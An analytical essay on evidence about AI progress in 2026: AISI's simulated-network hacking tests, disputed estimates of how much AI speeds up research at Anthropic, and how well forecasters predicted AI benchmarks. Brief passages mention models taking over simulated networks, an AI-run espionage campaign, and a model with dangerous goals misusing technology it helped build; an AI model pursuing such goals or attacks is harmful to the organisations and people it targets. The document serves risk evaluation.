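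An error in the network's configuration also gave the models a head start that AISI had not intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside. They had no passwords or accounts, but in effect they began with a foothold in the network. The Last Ones also began with the attacker inside the network, so neither AISI's April result for Mythos Preview nor its December result for the two OpenAI models shows that AI can get into a well-defended company from outside. AISI plans to test that separately in the next version of Zero Energy, with some runs starting outside the network and others from a deliberate foothold. It has not yet published results for any of Anthropic's models on the range.

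## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AISI can check whether a model has taken over a simulated network. AI research has no equivalent test, because a company can only measure how much AI speeds up its work by estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic made several such estimates in 2026, and METR worked inside the company from August to October to produce its own.

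The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's reasons for treating automated research as a danger. Very fast progress in a field such as weapons or energy could shift power between countries or within them. A model with dangerous goals could misuse the technology it was helping to develop. And if AI does AI research, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely this is, but the company's best guess was that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world.

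### The survey of 16 employees

By February, Anthropic's own tests had nearly stopped being useful for this question. In one internal set of tasks, a model improves machine-learning code and trains small models. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, had saturated or nearly saturated most of them. A second set used scaled-down versions of real research projects. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

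Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was far from automating its research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities, and was poor at changing a plan in response to new information. They also estimated that it had raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

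Anthropic let METR see the survey questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, describes several problems with them. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, but only the 0.1% estimate supports Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low".

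Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the people who had given reassuring answers in the same way, so the follow-up could hardly have made the model look more capable. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. (METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard.)

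The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and its most important table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical of such surveys anyway, because its trial of experienced programmers had shown that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument, so better survey questions would not have answered it. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because AI could not fully automate research. METR objected that research might still become dangerously fast if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

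METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR instead relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

### Faster coding, more productive staff and faster progress

In June, Anthropic announced that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that they came out days after the company had filed to go public. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

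The eightfold figure measures how much code people produce. Staff productivity is how much research they get done, including work that involves no code. The pace of progress is how quickly the models improve, which also depends on computing power. A large increase in code output can produce a much smaller increase in the pace of progress.

In July, Kwa used a standard economic model to connect them. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding before AI, and their code output has since risen by a factor $M$, their productivity has risen by

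$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Kwa assumed that they had spent half their time coding, so eight times as much code makes them $8^{0.5} = 2.83$ times as productive. The gain is much less than eightfold because extra code is less useful without more of everything else, such as ideas and decisions about which experiments to run.

For the pace of research, Kwa borrowed a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$S = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

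Here $C$ is the increase in computing power. Holding it at 1 isolates the effect of AI on the staff and gives $2.83^{0.55} = 1.77$. With eight times as much code, research would then go a little under twice as fast.

But that doesn't adjust for the length or value of the code. The second column below corrects for the extra length of AI-written code, using the rough factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial. The third also excludes half of the remaining code, on the purely illustrative assumption that it is worthless.

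| Increase in | Code at face value | Corrected for length | Also half worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Staff productivity | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Pace of research | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Kwa's best guess was that coding agents had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The model's main strength is that its estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If extra code were nearly useless without more ideas, sensible researchers would have shifted time from coding to thinking, and code output would not have risen eightfold. In the extreme case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled.

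That argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa accepts that they may write some code because it has become fun. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. The answer also depends heavily on $\beta$, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the same eightfold increase would make them 1.9 times as productive instead of 2.8.

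Surveys of staff gave higher numbers. In March, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold increase in productivity would make research 2.1 times as fast. In April, however, the company wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now. The post calls this very unlikely.

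Perhaps the staff were thinking of how fast they finished tasks. METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI and asked separately about speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

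Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* listed the threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research among those it had updated. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was more worried that a company would change its threshold, or otherwise get around it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

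In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

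METR was right about the wording. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a member of the public could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. The sentence may have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to 2 the company thought it was.

The August report also revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than the company's best released models. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz reckoned was about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Outsiders who judged Anthropic's research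 ability by its public models were therefore looking at weaker ones, and they might not have seen the gap from a general index.

METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

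### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The same day, METR published the results of its longer investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

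Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence they could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company calls AECI. METR compared how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025:

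| Analysis | Recent growth, compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

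The main interval rules out the possibility that the pace of progress stayed the same, but the low end of the other analyses comes close to no change. On this evidence alone, it is fairly safe to conclude that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but not that its pace has doubled. In February, the company thought, with low confidence, that progress was roughly steady. METR estimates that the acceleration had begun about four months earlier, though there may have been too few new models by February to detect it.

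METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but was very unsure of the number. It thought other causes had probably helped in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The figure is 1.7 according to Lifland and colleagues, who moved their forecasts of automated AI research to 2027 largely because of this study. In April, Anthropic had written about a doubling caused by AI. Both figures are below two, so Anthropic might not yet have met that standard in October. Cotra reads the July policy as requiring only that total progress double, with AI as a plausible cause, and therefore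 concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a filing for investors that week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What a doubling would require of the staff

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, argued that a doubling is a much bigger change than it sounds. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the company uses that power, and researchers mainly improve the efficiency.

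Suppose computing power and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so researchers must make discoveries three times as fast. They also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiments don't increase, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour ($3^2$).

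With less extreme assumptions, Cotra estimates that the required increase is four to nine times. It then has to keep growing, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. Cotra roughly guesses that the current increase is ten times, as if each researcher had ten days of work time for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelve times.

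This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from a few months before. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles when researchers become only 3.5 times as productive, partly because the formula leaves out the separate contribution of training. In Kwa's model, researchers would have to produce 100 times as much code for coding help alone to make them ten times as productive. Either AI now helps a great deal with the rest of research, the models leave out something important, or AI has not doubled progress. The staff's figure does not settle which is true, because such reports have been unreliable.

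Kwa had also pointed out that the standard Anthropic used in April, a doubling in the speed of research caused by AI, left out growth in computing power. If computing power rose eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, but the company would only just meet the standard.

### One jump or a steeper trend

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), questioned METR's reading of the index. After redrawing METR's graph in several ways, dprkay thought the data also fitted a single large jump with Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump might not happen again.

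Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. However, two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models, so dprkay suspects that they are different versions of those public models. If so, they add little new information about the trend.

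*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already suggested two explanations for the Mythos jump that don't involve AI speeding up research. Anthropic may have used far more computing power than usual, since Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new and larger class of model. In that case, progress might return to its old pace once computing power returned to its trend. Or the company may tune its models to its internal tests, which would inflate its index, AECI, compared with Epoch AI's. METR's finding about training counts against the first explanation. The second is harder for outsiders to check because AECI is Anthropic's own measure.

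The index may also share a weakness of METR's time horizons. Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. AI may improve more slowly at judgment, which may be what limits research.

### OpenAI's research tasks

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of figure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which looked at the tasks that the company's researchers actually gave to AI agents and estimated how often the agents finished without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

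That is rapid improvement, but it doesn't mean research went twice as fast. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and spends half an hour per task briefing the agent and checking its work. The agent completes 4.6 of them, and the researcher does the rest by hand. The work takes 21.2 hours instead of 30, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. If these tasks make up half of the job and AI doesn't help with the other half, the whole job goes only about 1.2 times as fast.

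The example could also be too pessimistic. An agent that does nine-tenths of a task and needs one correction has not completed it unaided, but it has saved most of the time. Agents can also try ideas that researchers would not have had time to try. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The company does not pay list prices for its own models, but this much use still suggests that it considers the help valuable.

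The success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A project needs all of its parts, so making monitoring almost effortless does little to speed up a team that is waiting for someone to fix the serving code.

Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue against forecasts of runaway progress. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or projections of METR's chart. This is a good reason to doubt that progress on benchmarks carries over fully to research. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies have different models and OpenAI counted completed tasks, while METR estimated how fast the models improved. Nobody has published both measures for the same company.

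### Evidence the public cannot see

METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the index, because it had other evidence that it considered more informative. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

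The redactions remove the information critics most need. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the current speedup are missing. METR also found no obvious obstacle to progress accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of possible obstacles is missing too. Outsiders can check the arithmetic on the index but can't verify the 80% figure.

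Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Convincing data on how AI speeds up research might well help a rival do the same, which is the outcome the threshold is meant to give warning of. The company also had an interest in how the results looked. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, when the study came out, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month. Fast progress appeals to investors, and it also supported Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down. But it suggested that the company had understated its progress in August and might already have crossed its own threshold.

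METR's record makes its judgment easier to trust than a company's own. In May it publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, even though Anthropic had the power to veto the whole review. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's staff therefore changed their minds because of what they saw.

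Still, METR saw only what Anthropic chose to show it. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Publishing all the evidence might therefore have started new arguments about the size of the speedup without settling the existing one.

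Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and has backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then ask other experts to examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, and Anthropic would not choose what they saw.

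## Which source was more accurate

Outsiders can't yet check how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but later evidence has gone some way towards settling the other six disputes. This is what each side claimed and roughly how wrong it was:

| Dispute | Commentators | Developers | Evaluators and formal tests | What settled it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, 2024 | Trade press blamed the models for low scores | Meta: models unlikely to disrupt security | Meta's test: best score of 0.05 on buffer overflows | Google's retest with tools two months later: 1.00 | Test too low by a factor of 20 |
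| Virology | Experts and forecasters: AI matches a top team after 2030; 27% of novices with AI finish the laboratory tasks | OpenAI raised its biological risk rating to High in 2025 | SecureBio: o3 beats 94% of virologists. Active Site: no clear benefit to novices | The test and the laboratory trial, both in 2025 | Test forecast at least five years late; laboratory forecast five times too high |
| Code generation | Outside experts: AI saves programmers 38–39% of their time | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | METR: tasks took 19% longer with AI | METR's trial; Anthropic's figure of over 80% in May 2026 | Experts expected a saving and got a slowdown; Amodei several months early or more |
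| Autonomous work | AutoGPT's fans, 2023: AI will soon run businesses. Critics, 2025: GPT-5 shows a slowdown | Anthropic: a model worked for over 30 hours | METR: GPT-5 manages tasks of about two hours | METR's later tests: up to 27 hours by November 2026 | Fans years early; critics wrong about a slowdown; METR's first figure perhaps a third too low |
| Espionage campaign | Security professionals: little evidence, nothing new | Anthropic: AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | AISI: models rarely finish the harder stages alone | Later tests made the account plausible, but nobody outside confirmed it | AISI's estimate of growth too slow; Anthropic's share unknown |
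| Mythos Preview | Schneier and others: publicity | Anthropic: better than nearly all humans at finding and exploiting flaws | AISI: early version about equal to GPT-5.5 | Harder exploit tests in May 2026 | Critics too low on exploits, by perhaps four months of progress |
| AI research | Greenblatt: a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 | Anthropic: "not yet by a factor of 2" | METR: about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Unsettled | Greenblatt probably too low |

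Seven of these errors understated AI's abilities and four overstated them. Commentators made the most errors, in both directions, but their records varied widely. AutoGPT's fans were years too early, while Ryan Greenblatt was right to doubt that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code on schedule.

Formal tests of models on their own mostly underestimated what the models could do. Trials with people were more accurate. The trials of programmers and novice biologists both contradicted experts' predictions, and nobody has overturned either result for the models of the time.

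Developers' claims about models they already had look fairly accurate, but outsiders have properly checked only one important claim, that Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits. Amodei was wrong about code, but that was a forecast, which is harder to get right than a description.

### Why famous disputes are a biased sample

The count of seven against four doesn't measure how often people underestimate AI, because a score that is too low becomes well known when someone gets a better one from the same model, while an inflated claim is often forgotten.

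Suppose evaluators run 100 tests, of which 80 measure a capability correctly, ten underestimate it and ten overestimate it. Other people later expose eight of the underestimates but only two of the overestimates. The public record then contains four times as many underestimates as overestimates, although the tests erred equally often in each direction. The 80 correct results don't appear in the record because nobody disputes them.

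Anthropic is involved in five of the seven disputes and METR in three, so a practice specific to either organisation could look like a general pattern.

### Forecasts scored in bulk

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of this bias because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, ran a contest to predict scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. They overestimated progress on another test, which measured how accurately image classifiers label deliberately altered pictures.

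The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions have known answers. Four were about AI tests, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
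|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. But a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all four misses, so the tournament is closer to evidence of one bad error than of four.

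The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate every technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of the panel's forecasts with what has happened since. The main results so far are:

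| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
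| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI was ahead of the typical forecast on nearly every question. This is partly because a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as early as 2026, but can't be shown to be too high until 2030.

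Some of the misses are also less impressive up close. The 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro came from GPT-5.2 solving five of 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. (Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the same period, and the set of problems changes over time.)

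Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A model gets no credit for a correct answer when the official answer is wrong, so corrections can raise scores without any change in the model. The 94% is therefore hard to compare with forecasts from 2025.

For the forecast about work, LEAP told its panel that AI assisted about 2% of work hours in late 2024, but the researchers behind that number later revised it to around 4%. People who answered 4% expected the share to double, and it actually rose by about 40%, so they did not really underestimate growth.

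A survey with a fixed deadline is a fairer test. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
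| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were not a typical group. Most came through AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress, and half expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030. Still, people who took fast progress seriously did not systematically underestimate test scores over one year.

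### Experts and superforecasters

Experts forecast the results of AI tests more accurately than superforecasters did. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in Steinhardt's contest, machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

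Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Perhaps superforecasters tend to expect things to stay roughly as they are, which helps on most questions about world affairs but hurts their forecasts of AI test scores.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Anyone choosing between one eminent expert and one superforecaster would probably do better with the median forecast of a dozen experts or a dozen superforecasters.

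The difference on AI may also be shrinking. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts.

AI researchers also have a mixed record of predicting AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander reviewed two surveys that asked them when AI would reach 32 milestones. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well, placing six milestones too early and six too late. Those surveyed in 2022 placed nine too late and none too early, and gave future dates for several things that AI had already done.

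Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something of medium difficulty, whatever the current date. The typical predicted date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. A forecast made this way may turn out to be right by coincidence, but the same person asked again just before the event would still predict that it was years away.

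Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who stretched their six-month forecasts to between six and 18 months would have done well. Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic roughly fits this rule. But Todd worked it out after seeing the results, and some forecasts were much worse. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

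### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding completely at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The writers considered this the most likely path, but their median forecasts were later.

After that, their main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 they switched to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

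| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | not given |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | not given |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

By early 2026, their dates were well after the scenario's, but they moved earlier three times during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's new task suite and to time horizons growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

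Nobody can check the scenario's final dates yet, but it also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, though they published the individual grades. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

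The project's staff also did well in the survey for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of them in the top 41 of 413 people. Their weakest answers were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. On this evidence they are good forecasters who slightly overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025.

If METR was right about Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues erred in the other direction in November, by underestimating the speedup from AI. They inferred from METR's study that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

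The model gave this result such a low probability that there is good reason to doubt the model, but the result could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if total progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, which would be much less surprising.

The new dates depend heavily on the larger number. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, and one based on staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong if Anthropic is unusual or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

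Agreement between methods had done little to prevent error before. In August the project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using three measures: time horizons, coding speed and company revenue. The three estimates were close, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. By November, however, they expected it to arrive much sooner.

### Test scores too late, practical effects too soon?

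These records suggest that forecasters expect AI to reach a given test score later than it does, and to have practical effects sooner than it does. In the seven disputes, all four overestimates were about practical results, such as whether AI helps a programmer finish faster. Nearly all the underestimates were about what a model could do in a test.

Todd admits he overlooked that steady progress looks slow at first, because going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. This could lead people to predict that models will reach a given test score later than they do. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every six months, starting from a score of 2%. It scores about 4% after six months and about 57% after three years. Someone who saw the first two-point gain and expected another every six months would forecast only 14% after three years.

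The same curve flattens near the top, so forecasts that assume a straight line are too high there. This may be part of why people expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which stood at 71.7% when many of them answered. Forecasts can be too high on hard tests too. *2025 in AI predictions* records a single person's guess of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%.

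The claim about practical effects is weaker. Forecasters in a 2025 survey predicted about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

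Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much it helps them. Most of the programmers in METR's first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. So people could underestimate how widely AI will spread while overestimating how much it will improve their work.

The survey's question about biological risk doesn't clearly show which source was more accurate. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating from Medium to High in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much AI helps non-experts. But the question depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own models, and the novices in Active Site's laboratory got little measurable help from AI.

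That leaves the narrower claim that people expect AI to improve the results of skilled work sooner than it does. The best evidence for it is two trials, one of 16 programmers and one of 153 novices, both using models from 2025. METR's study of Anthropic is evidence against the claim, because AI seems to have sped up research there more than forecasters expected. Two or three cases are too few to show whether the pattern was ever general, or whether it held in 2025 and has since ended.

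### Do extrapolated trends do better?

In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as individual experts, superforecasters, and the median of the whole group. The rule's performance is less impressive because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, and only a few were about AI.

A clearer case began in October 2025, when the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years, and Cowen one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated the date in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by extending a linear trend in models' Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower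 is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The trend implied that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so AI systems that kept improving were being compared with a fixed human score. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment also has an interest in making it because it runs a network of superforecasters.

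Live competition produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that chance could easily explain, though four of the professionals beat every individual system. Whether parity came in July or is still a short time away, the straight-line projection was much closer than Silver's estimate.

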